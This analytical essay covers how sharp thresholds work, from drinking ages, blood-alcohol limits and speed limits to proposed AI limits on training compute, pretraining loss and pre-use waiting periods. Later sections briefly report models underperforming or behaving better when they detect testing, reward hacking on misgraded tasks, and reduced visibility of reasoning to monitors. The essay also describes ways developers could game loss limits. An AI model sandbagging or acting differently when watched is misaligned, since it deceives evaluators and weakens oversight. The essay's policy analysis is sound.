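Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80 percent of the problems in a hacking test. Each update adds 2 points, testers run the full test after every third update, and the true success rate may be 4 points above the measured one. The warning level should then be no higher than 80 − 6 − 4 = 70 percent. If progress doubles to 4 points per update, the level has to fall to 64 percent, or testers have to check more often. A developer whose research is accelerating should expect its old warning levels to be too high. The margin should also be wider than this calculation suggests, because it leaves out the time needed to strengthen safeguards.

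An early warning alone does not solve the sorites paradox, since a model that scores 71 percent is hardly different from one that scores 69. But the official can defend an early-warning line more easily than a line at the danger itself, because crossing it only obliges the developer to prepare. The approach fails if the developer treats each warning as a reason to keep watching and never prepares.

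### When nobody can rule it out

In August OpenAI treated the chance that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold as a reason to apply the stricter controls. It had also strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Constantin reports that Anthropic did much the same on biology. Under such a policy, a developer acts as if a model has crossed the threshold unless it has good evidence that the model has not.

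Under the "cannot rule out" policy, weak evidence counts against the developer. Suppose the threshold is a true success rate of 80 percent on hacking problems. With 500 problems and the usual 95 percent confidence interval, the developer could rule out that rate only if the model scored about 76 percent or less. A score above about 83 percent would show that the model had crossed the threshold. Between those scores, the test doesn't show whether the model has crossed it, so the "cannot rule out" policy requires safeguards, while a policy that waits for proof does not. With only 50 problems, the model would have to score 66 percent or less to avoid the safeguards, so the developer has a reason to run a better test.

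The policy also settles some cases that testing cannot. If people still disagree after all the tests about whether an attack on a "well-protected" system counts, the developer cannot rule out that the model meets the definition. The developer must then apply the safeguards, and the official does not have to prove that this model is dangerous or that the previous one was safe.

Anthropic would probably have reached its research threshold about three months before the November determination if the policy had required action whenever a doubling was plausible. It had already said in its private August report that the acceleration had plausibly exceeded a factor of two.

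The drawback is that a developer may impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model. This becomes more likely as tests saturate, because a developer can rule out very little when all its tests are too easy. It may then be tempted to accept weaker evidence or change the threshold, especially if a release is waiting. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed even if it technically has not. He thinks both companies have made reasonable decisions so far, but wants them to honor a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing should not count. He would still let them loosen a rule on good evidence, with a much higher bar when the change affects a decision they are about to make.

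## Why arbitrary legal cutoffs hold

A legal cutoff, such as a voting age, is a sharp line that someone chose on a measurable scale. Cutoffs often stop a run of small steps that a vague standard such as "mature enough" would let through. In many countries a person can vote on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before, although one day makes no difference to her judgment. Repeating that reasoning one day at a time, as in the sorites, would eventually give toddlers the vote, but voting ages have not fallen this way. A few countries have lowered theirs to 16, and they did so by passing a law.

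### What a sharp line does

A fixed cutoff ends the argument over whether one more small step is acceptable. In an example Asgeirsson discusses, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott imagined a row of identical defendants whom the state must prosecute "within a reasonable time". Suppose each has waited one day longer than the last. One more day never seems to matter, but a court that does not want to try everyone or release everyone must eventually try one defendant and release the next. A judge applying a 70-day limit treats two such defendants just as differently, but she can cite a rule that existed before either case, and a prosecutor who wants a 71st day has to get that rule changed for everybody.

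A cutoff is also easy to check. A bartender can read a date of birth in seconds, but could not judge a stranger's maturity even over a whole evening. Under the "per se" laws that spread across the US in the 1980s, it is a crime to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, even if the driver does not seem drunk. The police therefore need a test result rather than an officer's opinion of how the driver walked.

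People can plan around a numerical limit if they know it and can measure themselves against it. Drivers have speed signs and speedometers. A drinking limit is harder to plan around, because few drinkers carry a breath tester and many don't know the limit. In a state survey, only 54 percent of drinkers could give Utah's new limit in the year it took effect (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Utah’s .05 BAC Per Se Law*).

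A number also lets people expect the same limit without speaking to one another. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. The station was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, now also known as a Schelling point. He argued that enemies in a war might both keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would leave each side guessing how much, where and in what circumstances.

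Once a legislature publishes a blood alcohol limit of 0.05 percent, drivers, police officers and judges can all expect one another to use it, even though nobody would arrive at that number by guessing what others would guess. They can also all recognize a breach. A driver at 0.06 percent might convince her friends that she isn't drunk, but not that she is under 0.05.

### Schelling fences

Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, applied focal points to cases where each concession makes the next one harder to resist. In his main example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might reasonably take five pills and give the money to charity. But he is then only 95 percent as pacifist as before, and he does not mind falling to 90 percent. At 90 percent he does not mind falling to 85, and so on until he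 is a murderer.

The self-torturer wanted the same things throughout, so choosing a sensible stopping point might have been enough for him. Gandhi's values change with each pill, so the original Gandhi has to bind his later selves to a limit. Alexander suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander calls a limit like this a Schelling fence, a focal point that people commit in advance to defend.

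A fence can also work by changing what people think they are choosing between. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. A player who decided early in the evening to stop at midnight can tell himself that the alternative is playing until morning, because no later time stands out as a stopping point.

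The same thing can happen to a group. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each followed by 1 percent of the people, and an atheist 49 percent who want to ban them all. Together, their followers outnumber the atheists 51 to 49. If the others let the government ban three religions they dislike, and the followers of those three drop out of the contest, the atheists lead 49 to 48 and can ban the rest. The religions would have done better to defend "ban no religion" from the start, since it is the one rule all 51 could easily agree on.

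These are thought experiments, but Alexander also gives a real case in which one exception did not lead to others. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions. He suggests that tradition has turned the exception into a focal point, or that it is too obvious to worry anyone else. Both explanations are plausible, but they are easier to give afterwards than beforehand. The idea of a Schelling fence would be more useful if someone could predict which exceptions will not lead to others.

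### Where the line falls

Holmes argued that a legal line could reasonably fall at any of several neighboring points. A simple model shows how little the choice between them may matter. Suppose a country is choosing a minimum age for some license. It has 100 people at each age from 12 to 20. Ten of the 12-year-olds are ready for the license, 20 of the 13-year-olds, and so on up to 90 of the 20-year-olds. Barring a ready person does 1 unit of harm, and allowing an unready one does 2:

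total harm = ready people barred + 2 × unready people allowed

| Minimum age | Ready people barred | Unready people allowed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| 16 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| 17 | 150 | 100 | 350 |
| 18 | 210 | 60 | 330 |
| 19 | 280 | 30 | 340 |
| 21 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

The best minimum age is 18, but a minimum of 19 would increase the harm by only 3 percent, and 17 by only 6 percent. Having no minimum would nearly triple the harm. Small changes near the best age add little harm overall because they prevent nearly as much harm as they cause. So even if 19 would do about as well as 18, that is not a reason to abolish the limit.

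The weight given to each kind of mistake matters more than the choice between neighboring ages. If allowing an unready person did nine times as much harm as barring a ready one, the best minimum would be 20 or 21. People who disagree about a cutoff may be disagreeing about how bad each mistake is, and evidence about 18-year-olds can't settle that.

In the model, an age limit of 18 also bars 210 people who are ready. An examiner who tested all 900 people and was right 90 percent of the time would bar only 45 ready people and allow 45 unready ones, for a total harm of 135. Testing would be better than the age limit unless the burden of each test exceeded about 0.2 units of harm. Endicott makes a similar point about law in general, that a precise rule can also be arbitrary if it departs from the reasons for having it. Cutoffs make most sense where individual judgment is expensive, unreliable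 or open to pressure. For driving, many countries set a minimum age and then require a test.

### Deaths at the age of 21

The US drinking age is a good test of whether an arbitrary line changes what people do. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups should be alike in almost everything except that only the older group can legally buy alcohol, so a sudden change at 21 is probably an effect of the law.

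When people turned 21, they drank on 21 percent more days, and their death rate jumped by 9 percent. Carpenter and Dobkin broke the jump down by cause in a 2007 working paper. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14 percent, suicides by 15 percent, and deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30 percent.

The design depends on nothing else changing suddenly at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, which applies it to drivers killed in crashes, notes that people around this age may also be leaving education or starting full-time work. But these changes happen at different ages for different people, so they are unlikely to cause a sharp jump at 21.

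The law creates the jump at 21 by reducing drinking among people below that age, so the jump does not mean that drinking becomes dangerous at 21. A limit of 20 would presumably move the jump to 20. The law can have this effect without stopping all underage drinking. Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar (1996), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, point out that minors can easily get alcohol from many sources, yet enough of them drink less to produce a visible difference in deaths.

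States have also changed their drinking ages in both directions, and 29 states lowered them between 1970 and 1975. According to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, a review of more than 49 studies found that alcohol-related crashes rose by 10 percent when states lowered the age. When states raised it to 21, these crashes fell by an average of 16 percent among people under 21.

### Utah's lower alcohol limit

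US limits on alcohol in drivers' blood started as high as 0.15 percent. Many states then used 0.10 for years, and every state had adopted 0.08 by 2005. On December 30, 2018, Utah became the first state to lower its limit to 0.05, and it is still the only one. Legislators had reasons to prefer the lower limits, even though any of these numbers could look arbitrary because the risk of a crash rises with every drink.

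Thomas and colleagues evaluated the change for the federal road safety agency. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent in Utah and 5.6 percent in the rest of the country between 2016, the last full year before Utah passed the law, and 2019, the first year it was in force. About 22 percent of drinkers said they had changed their behavior, most often by arranging another way home.

Other results make it less clear that the new limit itself was responsible. Among drivers in crashes, the share with blood alcohol above 0.15 percent was 22.5 percent lower than past trends predicted, although driving at that level was already illegal. Crash rates also fell during the 21 months after the law passed but before it took effect. Publicity may have made people generally more careful, and more than a quarter of drinkers surveyed in 2018 already believed the limit was 0.05.

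A longer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared Utah with Arizona, Colorado and Idaho. *Utah’s stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (IIHS, 2026) reports that alcohol-related crashes fell by nearly 9 percent over four years, and the share of crashes involving alcohol fell by 12 to 21 percent relative to the other states. When the researchers left out the pandemic, the reduction within Utah was larger but no longer statistically significant, because they had less data. Results for single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, were inconclusive.

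Deaths are harder to interpret. *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026) describes a study by Kaigang Li and colleagues in which alcohol-related deaths fell more in Utah than in six neighboring states. Other road deaths showed no such change, so a general improvement in road safety is a less likely explanation. But the main comparison used only 2016 and 2019, and Utah had unusually few alcohol-related deaths in 2019. State figures in the *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) show 27 in 2019, 48 in 2020, 61 in 2021, 67 in 2022 and 47 in 2023. The pandemic probably explains part of the rise.

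Portillo, Sugiarto and Willardsen (2024), in *Drink…then drive away*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They found a temporary fall in reported accidents, mostly those with only property damage, but no matching fall in insurance claims. They suspect that drivers reported fewer minor accidents. This is a serious objection to using counts of all crashes as evidence, but it applies much less to deaths, which drivers can hardly leave unreported. Scotland made the same change without reducing drunk driving or alcohol-related crashes, according to Streetsblog's *How Utah's New DUI Law Reduced Drunk Driving* (2022). One of the researchers there thought that drinkers needed another way to reach the pub.

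Utah's law probably prevented some drunk driving, but by how much is uncertain. The law did not produce the mass arrests that opponents feared. Police made 8,512 alcohol arrests under the per se limit in 2019, compared with 8,828 in 2016. In 2024, only 6 percent of drunk-driving arrests involved drivers whose blood alcohol was between the new limit and the old one, according to KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country*.

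### Raising speed limits by five miles an hour

US speed limits have mostly risen. For two decades before 1995, no state allowed more than 65 mph. By 2019, 41 states allowed at least 70, six allowed 80, and Texas allowed 85 on some roads.

Charles Farmer of IIHS compared death rates per mile in every state from 1993 to 2017, taking into account unemployment, the number of young drivers and seat belt use. As IIHS's *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* reports, each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit went with an 8 percent rise in the death rate on interstates and freeways, and a 3 percent rise on other roads. If the increases compound, going from 65 to 80 mph in three steps raises the death rate on the fastest roads by about 26 percent:

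1.08 × 1.08 × 1.08 ≈ 1.26

This risk creep has killed people, but the estimate for interstates and freeways, about 560 deaths a year, was roughly a tenth of what federal officials and some safety advocates had predicted in 1995 (Jensen, 2019, *Tracking the cost in lives of higher speed limits*). The states that raised their limits may also have differed from the others in some way Farmer did not measure. Still, a more local comparison points in the same direction. After Texas raised the limit on some freeways from 70 to 75 mph, crashes that killed or injured someone became 14 percent more common there, according to IIHS's *Lower speed limits*.

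### The unofficial limit

A cutoff can fail without anyone changing the number. Police officers often ignore drivers who are slightly over the limit, partly because speedometers and cameras are not perfectly accurate. Guidance from Britain's police chiefs has long suggested acting at 10 percent plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 79 mph on a 70 mph road. A driver who knows this can treat 79 as the real limit.

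The unofficial limit is also sharp, so it may stop drivers from creeping up further. But it lacks some advantages of a published law. Visitors may not know about it, neighboring police forces may use different margins, and a police chief can widen it without asking the legislature. Drivers can also use it to argue for raising the official limit, since "everyone does 79 anyway". If legislators agreed and posted 80, the same formula would let drivers reach 90.

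After Utah raised the speed limit on parts of an interstate from 75 to 80 mph, drivers there were more than twice as likely to exceed 80. Some of them may have been aiming for a little over the limit, whatever it was.

### Limits that follow the traffic

For decades, US engineers usually set speed limits near the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed when traffic flows freely. The reason, according to a draft of California's road-sign manual in Caltrans' *CTCDC Agenda Item 21-16* (2023), is that officials need a defensible way to set limits if they want to keep the public's confidence, and this speed marks the upper end of what is considered reasonable.

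The rule assumes that drivers choose their speed independently of the limit. If a higher limit makes them drive faster, the rule uses a reference point that moves. Suppose the limit is 65 mph and the 85th-percentile speed is 73. Officials raise the limit to 73, and speeds rise by half as much as the limit did, to 77. They raise it to 77, and speeds rise to 79. If r is the share of each increase that drivers add to their own speed, then

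total rise in the limit = first gap ÷ (1 − r)

Here the first gap is 8 mph and r is one half, so the limit eventually rises by 16 mph and settles at 81. If drivers matched every increase in full, it would never settle. (Real limits come in multiples of 5 mph, which can stop the process earlier or make a step larger.)

The Federal Highway Administration's current national manual, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), partly fixes this by listing the 85th-percentile speed as one of several factors, along with crashes, road design, nearby buildings, and people on foot or bicycles. On main roads through towns and suburbs, engineers should not rely on the 85th-percentile speed without considering the other factors. On freeways and rural highways, the limit should still be within 5 mph of that speed, but only if the other factors give no reason for a different limit and officials have considered practical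 ways to slow traffic.

The manual also says that if successive studies show the 85th-percentile speed creeping up, engineers should consider redesigning the road or enforcing the limit more strictly. Because it says "should", local officials can still raise the limit to match traffic. *Setting Speed Limits*, an Institute of Transportation Engineers guide that takes account of the manual's December 2025 revision, states more firmly that the speed people drive at describes their behavior and does not by itself establish what speed is appropriate.

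### Bunching just under the line

People and firms often stop just short of a cutoff, which economists call bunching. French firms took on extra legal duties when they reached 50 employees, and in 2016 the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that far fewer firms had 50 employees than 49.

Legislators sometimes want people to bunch just below a cutoff. A driver who stops drinking at 0.04 percent because the limit is 0.05 is less dangerous than if he had kept drinking. Bunching is a failure when people reduce the number without reducing what it stands for. If a factory owner splits a firm of 80 workers into two firms of 40 to stay under a size cutoff, the workers lose the rule's protection although their work hasn't changed. A regulator can count firms under the same owner together, but then she has to define "the same owner", which brings back some of the vagueness.

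She can also use bunching as evidence. A cluster of cases just below the cutoff and a gap just above it show that people know about the cutoff and would otherwise have crossed it. If the cluster grows while accidents stay the same, people have probably found a way to change the measurement without changing the danger.

### What makes a cutoff last

A lasting cutoff needs a scale that officials can measure and that the people under the rule cannot easily manipulate. Age is unusually good because people cannot change it, although they can forge documents. Headcount is much worse because an employer can change it by reorganizing. The number should also track the danger reasonably well, which is difficult for AI limits based on computing power.

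Someone also has to enforce the cutoff at the published number. If inspectors need a margin for measurement error, legislators can allow for it when they choose the number. For example, if they decide that 75 mph is the highest acceptable speed, they can set the limit at 70 and have the police act at 75.

Exceptions to a cutoff have to be few and narrow. The US Speedy Trial Act generally requires federal trials to begin within 70 days, but judges can exclude delays from that count if they serve "the ends of justice" better than a speedy trial would. This exception can be fair to a defendant whose lawyer needs more time to prepare, but it also brings back much of the argument about what delay is reasonable, which the 70-day limit was supposed to end.

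Finally, changing the cutoff should be possible but difficult. In the 1970s each state could change its drinking age on its own, and the ages ranged from 18 to 21. *Alcohol Research and Social Policy* describes the concern that young people would cross state borders to drink and put themselves at greater risk. In 1984, when 25 states had a drinking age of 21, Congress voted to withhold highway money from the others, and all of them had adopted 21 by 1988. The drinking age has stayed at 21, even though a group of college presidents argued in 2008 that drinking by 18- to 20-year-olds would be less dangerous if it were legal.

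In contrast to its policy on the drinking age, Congress ended the national speed limit in 1995 and let states set their own, and limits rose. This suggests that federal pressure helps keep a cutoff in place, but the comparison is imperfect. Most voters drive and few are between 18 and 20, so higher speed limits would have been more popular than a lower drinking age whatever Congress did.

A procedure that makes a legal limit hard to change can also preserve a bad one. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the limit hard to change in only one direction. Congress used highway money to get every state to lower its blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08 percent, but states could still adopt a stricter limit, as Utah did. This arrangement suits dangers where too loose a limit does much more harm than too strict a one. Where both mistakes are about equally bad, legislators would do better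 to require the same evidence for moving the limit in either direction.

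## Numerical limits proposed for AI

A numerical limit on AI, like any lasting cutoff, needs a number that officials can measure and enforce, that tracks the danger, and that developers cannot easily manipulate. Two limits on training compute are already law. In late 2026 the leading developers were arguing about what else to measure.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below that threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,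 whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

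Compute is fairly easy to estimate. For the main stage of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses at any one time) and might have been trained on 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. That comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European line and under the Californian one.

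Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Many used far fewer. According to backslashN, the figure includes the later stages of training. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

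One model above the compute threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, so it would still need a safety framework. But it only has to publish reports on new frontier models, and a very capable model can now fall outside that definition. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25 for large developers.

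Lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would help for a while, but the ability developers can get from a fixed amount of compute rises as they become more efficient. Suppose efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. A model that needs 10^26 operations this year will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Developers could therefore build an equally capable model below the lower threshold in a little over two years, or in about one year if efficiency improved ninefold annually.

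Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26 operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and later training. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research might therefore track its progress better than a limit on each run.

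Developers have less to gain from splitting a training run in two, because California adds the earlier training to the total. The same rule covers continued training of an old model, which Nesov suspects OpenAI and Anthropic often do instead of starting again. Enforcement in other countries is a bigger problem. As backslashN points out, some plans for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every computing center large enough to train a dangerous model. If smaller centers are enough, inspectors have many more places to watch.

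### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. Its pretraining loss is a score of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

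A lower loss is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model it had not released. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent, and Astra about 47 percent.

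Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives 0.68 to 0.70 as the range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities".

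Developers may soon reach that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a developer starting at 0.732 would reach the range in two and a half months and be past it in four. At the older rate, reaching it would have taken about a year and a half.

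Loss is useful as a warning because it sums up many abilities in one number and keeps improving after scores on ordinary tests have reached their maximum. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and a grading program rewards good results. They would then learn that a model was likely to be powerful before teaching it to act.

The link between loss and any particular danger is much weaker. Pachocki admits that he does not know what the new capabilities will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, unlike a critical mass of plutonium, which physicists can calculate.

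### Putting losses on one scale

Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Each company uses its own test data and units, so these numbers can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, though they look far better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves.

Part of the difference comes from how companies split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses are 1 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token sooner, even if its models predicted text no better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this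 distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

Officials would also need a shared test text to compare models. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which could exaggerate recent progress because newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested openly published models on code, web pages and other material, and the choice of text made little difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could assemble a common test fairly easily. The lack of a shared text is probably the easiest of the objections to fix.

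### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan's best objection is that a model can become much more capable without any change in its pretraining loss. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
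| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 gained their advantage over GPT-4o mainly from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do, not the most. But an official who clears every model with a loss above 0.70 is assuming that a model with a poor loss cannot be very capable, and o3 is a counterexample to that kind of reasoning. A developer can still treat a low loss as a warning, since a model that predicts text very well is likely to become capable with further training.

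The relation between loss and capability scores also changes over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that improvement in OpenAI's scores on the capability index had sped up much less than improvement in its loss. A fixed limit on loss therefore can't serve as a lasting limit on ability.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how far models improve if their pretraining does not. He took 19 openly published reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so the ratio is

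6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 percent

with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half.

Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over. Developers under a cap would move people and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could raise the 52 percent. But some later gains may depend on better pretraining, and those would run out. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that a developer could build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through further training alone. If they are right, even a strictly enforced cap might come too late.

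Slowing to half speed may still be worthwhile. But models held at the limit would keep getting more dangerous, so developers could not rely permanently on one agreed number.

### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer facing a limit on loss would want its models to look worse at predicting text. Ivanov, like Larsen and colleagues, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable.

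An auditor would notice that, but might miss a milder version. Suppose a developer trains its model to treat one token in a thousand as nearly impossible, with a loss of 50 each time. That adds 0.05 to the average loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 appears to have a loss of about 0.75. At OpenAI's recent rate, this would hide roughly four months of progress.

Developers could also distort the pretraining loss without lying. They could change how training winds down, or train the model on something other than predicting the next token. Kaplan stresses that this would cost them almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons for a new training method that happens to raise its loss. "Gaming" is vague too, so auditors would have to apply the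 word case by case after reading the training code and data. Auditors could also give the model a short round of extra training to see whether hidden abilities come back.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan prefers the capability index, arguing that a developer can lower its score only by selling a worse product or lying about the results. He overlooks that a developer could also test a good model badly. As GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores showed, a model can do much worse with one setup than another, so a developer could report the lower score and use the better setup. A model may also underperform when it detects that it is being tested. Whichever number developers choose, outsiders need enough access to run the tests themselves.

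### Whether a loss limit would make models less safe

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could push developers toward the riskier approach of putting smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks at that stage, and if one is graded incorrectly, the model may learn to get a high score on it instead of doing what people want.

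As evidence, Kaplan published the results of automated audits of four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misbehavior:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehavior score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence for his conclusion. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the test. The comparison leaves out the disputed case, a small model with very heavy reinforcement learning.

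OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. It found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the AI systems that monitor it to improve as well. Neither company has shown which risk is greater. A developer could find out more by training a small and a large model to the same capability score and comparing how often each misbehaves in situations it does not classify as tests.

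### Common limits without a number

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's article the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. His statement, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), contains no number, and OpenAI employees said the company was not yet making a specific proposal. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not a limit that OpenAI has promised to respect.

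OpenAI had a decent reason not to name a number. If it had proposed 0.70 on its own scale, rivals could have suspected that it chose the figure to suit itself, and they would have had to argue about tokens before discussing safety. But a company gives up nothing by endorsing a limit with no number, because nobody can ever show that it broke the promise. The call for a common limit also does little to help developers coordinate. If two developers each promise to stop at "a common limit", neither knows where the other will stop, whereas Schelling's armies could both keep to "no gas" without talking.

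### Waiting periods

Other proposals would limit the pace of development instead of any model's ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for coordinated limits on the rate of progress, mainly because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlines possible legislation and includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under one of his proposals, a developer that finishes a more capable internal model would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Evaluators could study the model in the meantime.

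Suppose the wait is 14 days, the company finishes a new model every 45 days, and each model makes its research 20 percent faster than the previous one. The company then goes without the extra speed for 14 of every 45 days. This slows its research by only about 5 percent, so the main benefit of the wait for now is time for testing.

The wait would matter much more if AI self-improvement became very fast. If each model could build its successor in two days, there could be about 180 generations in a year without a wait. With a 14-day wait before each model could start on the next, there could be at most about 23. Hiring more people or buying more computers would not shorten the wait. A fixed delay therefore has the advantage of slowing development only a little at ordinary speeds but a great deal in the situation that worries Amodei most.

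Inspectors can check whether a company waited by looking at its records of when training ended and who used the model. Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. A company that keeps training the same model has a slightly better version every day, and could call each one an update. If the rule exempted any version less than 1 point better than the version in use, a company could improve its model by 50 points in 60 updates and never wait. The rule should instead measure improvement from the last version that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger another.

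A wait does not limit how capable models become, and rivals who ignore it may gain an advantage, which is why Amodei wants a law. He says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In the meantime, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A single postponement is easier to carry out than a standing rule, but it leaves other companies no rule to follow once it ends.

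### Combining the numbers

Each of these limits has a different weak point:

| Limit on | Can outsiders measure it? | Link to danger | Easiest way around it | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from records and chips | Weakens as training gets more efficient | Better training methods | European Commission, California's attorney general |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, with a shared test text | Misses gains from later training | Raising the loss on purpose | None yet |
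| Capability index | Only after training, and less well as tests become too easy | Closer, but may miss a particular danger | Testing the model badly | None yet |
| Days before use in research | Yes, from the company's records | Buys time but does not limit ability | Calling a new model an update | None yet |

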